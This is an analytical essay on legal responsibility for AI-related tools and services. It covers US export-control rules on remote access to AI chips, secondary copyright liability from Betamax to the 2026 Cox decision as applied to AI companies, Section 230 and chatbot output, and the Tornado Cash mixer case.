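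### Applying the catch-all to AI training

AI chips are listed items, so selling the best ones to China already required a licence, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could lawfully import the chips and rent them to a company in Beijing that could not have bought them.

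On 13 May 2025 BIS responded with a policy statement. It did not declare renting to be an export. Instead, BIS (2025) identified three activities that may need a licence under Part 744, all involving the training of AI models for parties with headquarters in certain countries. These are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, together with Macau (the "listed countries" from here on). The activities are:

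- supplying advanced chips, or equipment containing them, to anyone who the supplier knows will use them for such training, including a data-centre company
- changing the use or user of chips that a data-centre company already has, knowing that the new user will do such training
- as an American person or company, providing support or performing any contract, service or job, knowing that it will be used for such training or may assist it

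In each case the supplier must also know that the model itself is for weapons of mass destruction or for a military-intelligence use or user. A chip exporter sells to a data centre, the data centre rents computing power to a developer, the developer trains a model, and somebody then chooses what to do with it. The exporter has to know about that choice before the model exists, and a general-purpose model may have no settled use even when training ends.

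The statement repeated that exporters may not blind themselves to warning signs, and BIS published guidance on red flags with it. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* lists some of them, including customers that buy far more chips than they did before the 2022 controls or have no evident business or infrastructure for training AI. BIS advised sellers to check when a customer was incorporated, obtain an end-use certificate, and get written confirmation from the data centre that it could operate the equipment.

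Miller & Chevalier regard the statement as a quiet expansion of the catch-all. The definition of knowledge stayed the same, but the firm points out that the statement put data-centre companies on notice that Chinese customers might be training models for military intelligence, which could make it easier for BIS to attribute knowledge to those companies. The argument has some force, but a warning about a whole class of customers is weak evidence about any one of them. BIS also kept the option of adding foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support the prohibited uses, even if the companies have broken no rule.

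### The rule of November 2026

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes the exporter's knowledge much easier to establish. Under its new section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if she knows it will give companies from listed countries access to a significant volume of computing power. This applies even if she doesn't know what they will compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. A company counts as coming from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese group cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

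Chips in several data centres count together if the operator has networked the sites to work as one. The rule also covers foreign-made equipment that contains covered American chips, however small their share of its value. BIS decides licence applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

Suppose an exporter ships chips to a data centre in Thailand with no customers from listed countries, and a year later the operator rents most of the building to a Chinese developer. The exporter did not know at the time of sale that this would happen. But according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the owner or operator must then obtain a licence. The duty falls on whoever controls the chips when their use changes, even if that company took no part in the original export. Operators that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027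 to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers that they do not pose the same threat. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the customer must use the access only for this purpose, and reporting requirements apply. This exception also depends on use, which the operator may struggle to check because the same chips can rank videos at one time and train a language model at another.

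A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

### What 12,000,000 units amounts to

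A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Chips perform short operations faster than long ones, so multiplying by length makes the figures comparable. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 give 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not counting a shortcut for sparse data that the official measure also excludes.

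- One H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units
- Chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A customer therefore needs access to at least 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. The same calculation gives very different numbers for an older and a newer Nvidia chip.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | Units per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
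| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |

Data centres usually install these chips eight to a server, so the threshold equals about 95 servers of H100s or 42 of B200s. Eight H100s cost about $200,000 in early 2025, so the chips in 95 servers would have cost about $19 million. That is a substantial order for a start-up but a small one for a large technology company.

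Whether 757 chips are enough to train a powerful model depends on who is using them. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, which would take 757 chips more than four and a half years. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported about 2.8 million hours for its V3 model of December 2024. It used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same processing performance. 757 of those chips would finish the training in about five months. A company could therefore train a model close to the best of its time without exceeding the threshold. As chips get faster and training gets more efficient, a fixed threshold will apply to more ordinary customers and also let companies train more capable models without exceeding it.

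### Customer and volume as stand-ins for harm

The May 2025 statement depends on knowledge of a harmful use. The November 2026 rule still contains the word "knowledge", but the exporter now has to know about the data centre's customers and how much computing power they will get. An operator can find these facts in its contracts and in company registers. They are proxies for what the government cares about, which is whether the chips will contribute to a weapon or an intelligence operation.

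A knowledge test works poorly when a supplier has many customers who each have a small chance of doing harm. In an invented example, a data centre rents to 50 large Chinese companies, each with a 3% chance of training a model for a military-intelligence agency. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one company does so is 1 − 0.97<sup>50</sup>, or about 78%. The operator can be fairly confident that at least one tenant is doing prohibited work, but 3% is not a high probability for any particular tenant, so an operator that judges tenants one at a time could lawfully serve all 50.

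Section 744.24 requires a licence before the operator can receive chips to serve any tenant above the threshold. On average, 48 or 49 of the 50 will have no connection with military intelligence. As with the filter for fraudulent messages, the case for intervening depends on how much it burdens innocent tenants. The burden is modest if a licence application takes two weeks and usually succeeds, but if it takes a year or usually fails, the requirement has much the same effect as a ban on large Chinese customers. BIS has promised to consider each case but has not yet had time to establish a record.

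The stand-ins also miss some harmful customers. A weapons institute that rents 700 H100s is below the threshold, as is a company that rents 700 in each of two unconnected data centres. The older catch-alls still apply to both, but only if the supplier knows about the use. A state could also hire a developer headquartered in an unlisted country. To counter hidden ownership, BIS requires data centres and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. An operator can trace ownership more reliably than it can guess what a model will be used for, but a determined buyer can still put several companies between itself and the lease.

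Unlike the chemical treaty, this rule restricts large quantities even when they fit the customer's purpose. A supplier needs a licence to rent 5,000 chips to a Chinese carmaker developing driver assistance, even if the carmaker needs all of them. The rule is a precaution against what a customer could do with the capacity. This precaution is easier to defend for AI training than for most general tools, because a model trained for one purpose is often useful for others, and the data centre's operator will not see how the model is used after training.

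Shortly before the rule, Nvidia adopted its own proxy for risk. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that the company told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A supplier can easily audit that share, but it is a poor measure of risk. A very large provider could pass despite a huge Chinese business, while a small one could fail because of a single Chinese customer, such as an online shop.

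### The government's case and the objections

According to a press release from BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule's text calls it "a logical extension" of those restrictions and warns that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, made a similar argument for a bill on remote access that has passed the House of Representatives. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) quotes him as calling the cloud "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. A ban on shipping chips to China achieves much less than it appears to if a Chinese developer can train the same model on the same chips in Malaysia.

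The gap seems to have been large. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. One company, Megaspeed of Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, and American officials also suspect it of smuggling chips into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presents trade statistics suggesting that large numbers of AI servers reached China through countries such as Malaysia. That supports the new licences for Malaysia and its neighbours more directly than it supports a limit on renting, because smuggled servers can be used in China without remote access.

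Lawyers for the industry object to BIS's account of whether earlier data-centre arrangements were legal. Morrison Foerster considers several of its claims significant but contestable, and Wiley concludes that American export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing this kind of remote access. An operator that had no reason to suspect a weapons use could reasonably have relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. It now has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The government can change its policy for new leases, but penalising an operator for relying on the government's published view would be hard to justify.

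The process has drawn criticism too. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments. The public has until 19 January 2027 to respond to rules already in force. Advance notice might have prompted a rush of shipments, but without it nobody outside government could test the threshold or the rules on linked data centres before they took effect. Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment on both. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and BIS issued it at their direction.

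The commercial effects appeared quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that banks paused loans for related projects, and that some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The rule may not have caused all of this, because the Megaspeed investigation became a scandal in the same month and Nvidia had already begun to limit its customers' Chinese business.

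*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, an earlier SemiAnalysis article (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), supports some restrictions but warns that badly designed ones damage American interests. The worry is plausible in this case because Chinese developers have other options. SemiAnalysis expects that they may train models at home and run them abroad. They can also build data centres in the United States and use them from China, which Nanos and colleagues say is still legal. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip that never leaves the United States. A rule based on who may use the chips, rather than where they go, would cover that case.

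### Model weights

For a short time the US government also planned to control the trained models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule rescinded most of it, including 4E091. No entry on the list now specifically covers model weights.

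Unpublished weights are still subject to the general regulations. According to Wiley, BIS has long held that making software available for download abroad is an export, but that letting foreigners use it on an American server without receiving the code is not. A developer that sends its weights to a foreign company is exporting them, and needs a licence if it knows the company will use them to design a nerve agent. If the company instead uses the model through a website, the weights are not transferred, so there is normally no export of them to license. Export law is therefore weakest for hosted models, although their providers can see more of what users do than almost any other supplier can.

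Open weights are outside the regulations for a different reason, which is that they are published. Published information and software are generally not "subject to" the regulations, and posting on a website open to everyone counts as publication if people are free to pass the material on. The catch-all clauses for weapons apply only to items that are subject to the regulations, so a developer needs no licence to post weights for the whole world, even if some weapons programme will very probably download them. The exclusion protects scientific papers and open-source software, which could hardly exist if every author had to consider every reader. But it also gives developers an odd incentive. Sharing weights only with vetted researchers does not count as publication, so the catch-alls still apply and the developer takes on more legal risk by being more cautious.

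Licence terms can affect whether a model qualifies for the exclusion, because the regulations allow no restrictions on further dissemination. A developer could lose the exclusion by forbidding people to share the weights with anyone outside a company or country. A ban on using the model for weapons restricts use but leaves people free to share the weights.

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt the developer's later work for particular users from export controls. The restrictions on American persons apply to services as well as goods, including services that involve no controlled item. If a foreign missile laboratory downloads an open model and asks its American developer to help adapt it, the developer may need a licence to provide that help, even by email.

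## Video recorders, file sharing and internet access: liability for what users do

Under American copyright law, an internet company can know that a particular household's connection carries pirated music and keep selling the connection without being liable for contributing to the piracy. The Supreme Court ruled this way in March 2026, after more than a century of cases about products that people can use lawfully or unlawfully. Export law is much stricter with suppliers. An American exporter who knows that a foreign buyer will use ordinary steel vessels to make nerve agent needs a licence to ship them.

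The person who makes an unlawful copy is a direct infringer. Other people can be secondarily liable in two ways, which judges defined because the Copyright Act does not. Vicarious liability applies to someone who profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, such as the owner of a hall where bands perform songs without permission. The owner can be liable without knowing about the infringement. Contributory liability applies to people who help or encourage infringement, and most of the argument has been about how much they must know or intend.

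*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) traces the contributory rule to a 1911 case about a silent film of the novel *Ben-Hur*. The Kalem company sold copies of the film to dealers, and theatres infringed the author's rights by showing it. The Supreme Court accepted that a seller of spirits is not an accomplice merely because he knows or supposes that a buyer will use them unlawfully, but it held Kalem liable because the company had advertised its film for the infringing performances. In 1971 a federal appeals court stated the rule more broadly, saying that anyone who knows of an infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it is liable. Lower courts used this formula for more than fifty years.

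### From Betamax to Grokster

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, arguing that owners infringed copyright by taping broadcasts and that Sony had supplied the means. Sony knew that customers would tape copyrighted programmes, but it could not know which customers would do so, and it had no control over a machine after selling it. An appeals court still found Sony liable, partly because it considered infringement the recorder's main use.

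The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Sony v. Universal* (1984) by five votes to four. It borrowed a rule from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary goods with substantial lawful uses. The recorder only had to be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and the Court found two. Some copyright owners, including the major sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, did not mind people taping their programmes. The Court also held that taping a programme to watch later was fair use even without permission. It reasoned that copyright owners need effective protection, but should not be able to control trade in a machine that people also use for unrelated and lawful purposes. Ochoa recounts that the justices first voted five to four for the studios, but Justice O'Connor then changed sides.

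A test of a product's capabilities can be applied on the day of release because it does not depend on who later buys the product or how most buyers behave. The mailing function would pass easily, but so might a tool that nine in ten users abuse. File-sharing software soon raised that problem.

Napster let people copy music from one another's computers and kept a central index of the files. In 2001 an appeals court held that it was probably liable, because it could search the index and exclude users, and Napster closed. Two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, distributed software that worked without a central index. The companies could neither see nor stop what people did with the software after downloading it. An expert for the studios estimated that nearly 90% of the files on one network infringed copyright, but an appeals court held that *Sony* protected the distributors because the software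 also had lawful uses.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that *Sony* prevents courts from presuming bad intent from a product's design alone, but lets them consider other evidence of intent. Anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results. The Court found evidence of this inducement in the companies' conduct: they had courted former Napster users, made no attempt to develop filters, and sold advertising that earned more the more people used the software. The lack of filters would not have been enough on its own.

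The Court in *Grokster* did not decide whether the software's lawful uses were well enough proved to satisfy *Sony*, a question that matters for general components. Three justices thought the evidence was too weak. Three others thought it was about as good as Sony's had been, since only about 9% of Betamax recordings had been authorised. A distributor that released identical software without seeking infringing users might have won, so the ruling gives makers more reason to be careful about what they write in advertisements and emails than to change the product. Inducement has also come up outside copyright, in the Federal Trade Commission's case over the AI writing tool Rytr.

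### Cox and the 163,148 notices

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Record companies led by Sony Music hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects people sharing copyrighted music and records their internet addresses. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices in roughly two years. Each notice identified a subscriber's account, but could not identify which member of a household or customer of a coffee shop had shared the music.

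Cox sent a warning after the second notice about an account. After further notices, it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber phoned. After thirteen notices, it could end the service permanently. It did this to only 32 subscribers in the period, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also produced messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and preferred to protect revenue. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that the notices identified. Both accounts could be true if most households stopped after a warning and Cox tolerated a few persistent infringers who paid on time.

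A jury found Cox contributorily and vicariously liable for the infringement of 10,017 works. It found the infringement wilful and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 a work. The appeals court rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they downloaded, so Cox did not profit directly from piracy. It upheld contributory liability, reasoning that a supplier is culpable enough if it knows the recipient will use its product to infringe. It also ordered a new assessment of damages.

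On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them. Under his opinion, a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to infringe with its service, and a copyright owner can show that intent in only two ways:

- inducement, which means that the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts
- tailoring, which means that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use

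Cox had discouraged piracy with warnings and suspensions and had done nothing to promote it. Internet access also has lawful uses. A provider does not show intent merely by knowing that a customer infringes and failing to do enough about it. The majority reasoned that when Congress wants to make one person liable for another's wrong, it normally says so. The Copyright Act contains no such provision, so the Court was "loath to expand" liability beyond its precedents.

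Ochoa finds the word "only" hard to justify because *Sony* and *Grokster* each described one way to establish or escape liability without ruling out others, and because the majority hardly discussed the lower courts' fifty years of rulings on knowledge and material contribution. He also objects that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further contact with most buyers after selling them a recorder, while Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and learned more from each notice about the accounts it was choosing to serve.

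That objection is strong for hosted software, whose providers also act again with every call. A model's host, for example, can refuse one request and answer the next. The objection is weaker on Cox's own facts, because Cox could only disconnect an entire household, which Ochoa himself considers disproportionate. The majority's rule nevertheless applies regardless of how easily a provider could have stopped the infringement.

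Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the new limit. She argued that earlier decisions had left room for other common-law rules, such as liability for aiding and abetting. She also worried that access providers would now have little reason to keep a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) gives internet companies a "safe harbour" from copyright claims if they meet certain conditions, including having a reasonable policy of this kind. Cox had failed to meet that condition but won anyway, and its lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would no longer do anything for companies in its position. In one of Sotomayor's examples, a shop can sell a new connection without risk to a customer who says his last provider cut him off after years of piracy.

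The majority replied that the 1998 Act creates defences and does not make anyone liable. That is a fair reading of the text, but it does not address the concern about how companies will behave. The effect may be limited to access providers. Companies that store users' files can still face direct or vicarious liability, neither of which requires bad intent, so Ochoa expects them to keep removing material when copyright owners complain. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress could also change the rule, either by defining material contribution in the statute or by making some of the safe-harbour conditions compulsory.

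### Knowing that some customers will do harm

Sotomayor decided the case on the law of aiding and abetting, which the Court had considered twice in the previous three years. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their services to recruit and raise money, and their algorithms recommended some of its posts. The Court unanimously found for the companies, holding that a defendant aids and abets a wrong only by consciously and culpably taking part in it to help it succeed. The platforms had given the group no special treatment, and the link between their services and the attack was remote.

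Mexico's case against gun manufacturers, *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), was about physical products. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. To get around it, Mexico alleged that the makers had aided dealers who sold guns illegally to buyers for the drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that such sales took place and that the makers knew it, but Mexico did not identify any particular illegal sale that the makers had assisted. The makers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly shown that the makers knew which dealers were breaking the law. Such a general claim needed evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", but the Court found only that the makers had been indifferent to the illegal sales.

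In both cases the defendants knew that some of their customers would do serious harm, but that knowledge was not enough to make them liable. A claimant also has to show that the defendant meant to help. The easiest way is to connect the defendant to a specific wrong. Sotomayor gives the example of someone who hands over a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. A court could infer that the supplier intended to help, even if he did not want anyone to die. Without such a connection, the help must be so extensive, or so unlike ordinary service, that a court can infer the same intent from it.

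The notices Cox received did not meet this standard because they identified connections rather than the people using them. Cox could be nearly sure that someone would infringe again over a given family's connection, but could not tell whether it would be a parent, a teenager or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of its customers were regional internet companies with thousands of subscribers of their own, much like the distributors between the gun makers and the dealers.

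A company that hosts a language model often knows more than a gun maker about how customers use its product. If it knows only that 100 of a million calls are harmful, its position is like the gun maker's. If a reviewer reads a customer's plan to attack a named person and the company goes on helping, it is much closer to someone who hands over a gun knowing what the recipient plans to do. This difference matters in lawsuits over violent users of chatbots, where the provider may have a record of the conversation. In copyright law after Cox, such a record would not establish contributory liability unless the provider had also encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it.

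### Protection by statute

Legislatures have also protected intermediaries directly, though knowledge still matters under some of these laws. The most generous is Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, which forbids treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Someone defamed by a Facebook user can therefore sue the user but not Meta. Since 1997, American courts have applied this protection even when the service knew of the post and left it up. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so Cox could not rely on it.

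European law gives less protection to a host that knows about illegal material. Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for material it stores for users as long as it does not know the material is illegal. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the material or block access. When a victim claims damages, the host loses this protection even if it was only aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A notice counts as knowledge if a diligent host could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the material is illegal.

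| Rule | What it covers | If the provider learns of one illegal item and does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US) | Other people's content; most civil claims, but not copyright or trademark | It keeps its protection |
| DMCA safe harbour for hosts (US) | Material that users store; copyright claims | It loses its protection for that item |
| EU rule for hosts | Material that users store; any illegal content | It loses its protection for that item |
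| EU rule for access providers | Data passing through a network; any illegal content | It keeps its protection, though a court can order it to act |

None of these rules requires a provider to monitor everything its users do. A provider that loses its protection from liability is not automatically liable, because the victim still has to prove a claim under the ordinary law. A European access provider in Cox's position would have had its own protection, so European and American law differ most clearly in how they treat hosts.

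The European rule suits a general service well, because the duty begins only when someone identifies a particular item, and the host can remove that item without banning the user. Its weakness is that the host decides under threat of liability. If a restaurant complains that a bad review is defamatory, the host loses almost nothing by deleting it but risks liability by leaving it up. Section 230 removes that pressure, but when a post really is defamatory, the people who can delete it may have no legal reason to.

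### When the model composes the output

These shields assume that the harmful material came from a user. If someone pastes a defamatory paragraph into a chatbot and asks it to correct the commas, the defamation is the user's. But if a user asks who a local councillor is and the model invents a fraud conviction, neither the user nor any other person wrote the accusation. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks a service loses its immunity if it helped to create the content, according to Magzter's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. The statute supports his view, since it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of that information.

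No appeals court has settled the question for chatbots, but trial judges in California have ruled on social media companies that use generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), where a judge held that a platform keeps its Section 230 immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts, with *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026). In those two cases, judges accepted that a platform may lose the immunity if its own AI tools enhance or rewrite advertisements. *Bouck*, decided on 24 March 2026, is more important for model makers. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), it could end the immunity for advertising that a platform's generative tools produce, if other courts follow it. But Katten points out that the ruling does not bind other courts and that the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

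The direction of these rulings seems right. Deciding whether a post stays up is an intermediary's traditional work, whether a person or a program decides, but writing the sales pitch for a fraudulent investment is not. Many cases will be mixed, because a prompt can contain anything from a vague request to nearly the whole text. According to Reason, the law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts may end up treating the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status without clear precedent. Miers, quoted in the same article, finds it hard to justify liability when a company has taken reasonable precautions and the user deliberately gets around them, and expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

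AI companies have had little reason to ask courts whether Section 230 applies to them, because a company that can win under ordinary defamation law would be taking a needless risk by raising the question. OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia this way in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and it treated OpenAI's extensive work to reduce errors as evidence that the company had not been negligent.

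Plaintiffs have also avoided the question of who counts as the speaker by suing over design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a teenager who took his own life after months of conversations with a chatbot argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* explains that the state's highest court accepted a similar distinction between design and speech for social media on 10 April 2026, when it let the state sue Meta over Instagram features that allegedly encourage compulsive use by children.

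In Europe, the hosting rule protects a service from liability for information that "a recipient of the service" provides. A social network that stores an AI-made picture is a host if a user posted it. A chatbot's answer is much harder to describe as information that the user provided. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses this protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge or control of the material, for example by helping sellers improve their listings. A service whose model writes the listings has, if anything, a more active role.

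### Applying Cox to AI companies

Cox limits liability only for copyright infringement that someone else commits. If the company running an image generator is itself making the infringing picture, it is a direct infringer, whatever its intentions. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, whose service Hailuo AI generates pictures and videos from text prompts, both for direct infringement and for infringement by its users. In May 2026 a federal judge in California allowed both claims to proceed.

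Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) summarises the studios' allegations that MiniMax marketed its service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", advertised it with AI-made images of their characters, and paid Instagram users to do the same. The judge held that this targeted advertising was enough to allege inducement. The reasoning is close to that of the 1911 *Ben-Hur* case. A provider can avoid an inducement claim on this basis by advertising only with characters it has the right to use.

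The case against Midjourney, another image generator, tests whether a company can be liable without such obvious advertising. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment against similar claims by Disney and Warner Bros., arguing that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios answered that Cox does not protect companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Both sides state the law correctly, so the dispute is about what Midjourney did.

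The case most relevant to software libraries is *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*. NVIDIA distributes the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit for building language models. Book authors alleged that the toolkit included scripts to download and prepare The Pile, a collection of training data that contained about 196,640 books from a pirate library. NVIDIA (2026) argued that the download was an optional configuration, available only if a user modified the script, and that it had never promoted the toolkit as a way to get copyrighted books. On 5 May 2026 the judge let the contributory infringement claim go ahead.

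Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that the judge considered the scripts and not the whole toolkit. The toolkit has many lawful uses, but the authors suing NVIDIA alleged that the scripts' only purpose was to make infringement faster, so the scripts could count as a service tailored to infringement. The judge also held that inducement does not require advertising, because writing and distributing code to fetch the files could be enough encouragement.

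NVIDIA argued that the user made the harmful choice by switching on the download when running the code. But the user did not have to supply the target, because NVIDIA had allegedly written the dataset's name into its own code. A similar problem would arise if the mailing function's author included an optional setting that loaded a particular stolen address list. The authors still have to prove their case, and they may struggle to show that the code was tailored to infringement, because The Pile contains much besides pirated books. But a maker cannot assume it will escape liability for a harmful component just because that component is a small part of a useful package.

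A ruling against Twitter, now called X, is harder to reconcile with the Cox decision. A photographer's company said that it had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about specific pictures and that Twitter had ignored them. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that on 31 March a California judge let the copyright claims proceed, noting that Cox, the company, had at least tried to discourage infringement. The law firm concludes that the Cox decision does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringement. Yet the Supreme Court had said six days earlier that knowledge and insufficient action are not enough for liability, and ignoring complaints does not encourage anybody to infringe. Other judges may well refuse to follow the ruling. Until an appeals court decides, a company that hosts AI models would be unwise to ignore such notices.

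Cox has already ended claims in other cases. Ritti and Whitford's *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies* (2026) reports that a judge had just allowed authors to add a contributory claim against Meta when the Supreme Court's decision cast doubt on it. News publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their claims that the companies had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. The New York Times and the Daily News later tried to add new contributory theories against Microsoft. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), the judge refused because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints, so his refusal does not establish that such theories are wrong.

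Copyright owners will probably rely more on vicarious liability, which the Cox decision did not change. The vicarious claim against NVIDIA failed, at least for now, because the company had no power to stop people from using a toolkit they had downloaded, and the authors suing it had not shown that access to The Pile attracted customers. The provider of a hosted image generator is more exposed because it can refuse prompts and, if it charges by the image, earns money from each infringing one. Cox earned the same flat fee whatever its subscribers did. Hosting therefore makes it easier for a provider to prevent harm, but also easier for copyright owners to hold it liable.

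Trademark law still has a rule much like the one the Supreme Court rejected in *Cox*. Under *Inwood v. Ives*, a 1982 decision, a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. The Court also narrowed secondary liability for patents in 2026, which leaves trademark law as the exception (Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights*). For example, a customer might use an image generator to make labels for counterfeit handbags, copying the handbag company's logo and a copyrighted photograph. If the company sends the provider proof and the provider keeps serving the customer, the provider could be liable for the trademark infringement but not for the copyright infringement.

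## Tornado Cash: responsibility for code its authors could no longer change

Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum network that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Roman Storm, Roman Semenov, Alexey Pertsev and other contributors launched it in 2019, and in 2020 they permanently gave up the power to change its core. North Korean hackers later used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars. Prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands have tried to hold the three founders responsible, though none of the founders could have switched the core off.

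### How the mixer works

Ethereum records every payment on a public ledger called a blockchain. The ledger shows addresses rather than names, but anyone who connects an address to a person can follow that person's payments in both directions. A mixer breaks the trail. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, explained the process for a federal appeals court:

1. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), to a pool that takes deposits of exactly that size.
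2. She receives a secret key that works like a password.
3. Later she presents the key, and the pool sends 100 ether to a different wallet, which has no visible connection to the first.

Each pool is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs automatically when somebody sends it money or instructions. Nobody approves the deposits or withdrawals.

A pool with one user hides nothing, because an observer who sees 100 ether go in and 100 come out knows whose it is. If 1,000 people have made deposits and all are equally likely to be the owner, the observer's chance of guessing correctly is one in 1,000. Thieves therefore need many other people to use the pool, especially when laundering large sums. At $3,000 an ether, roughly the price in April 2022, laundering $455 million through the 100-ether pool takes about 1,500 deposits.

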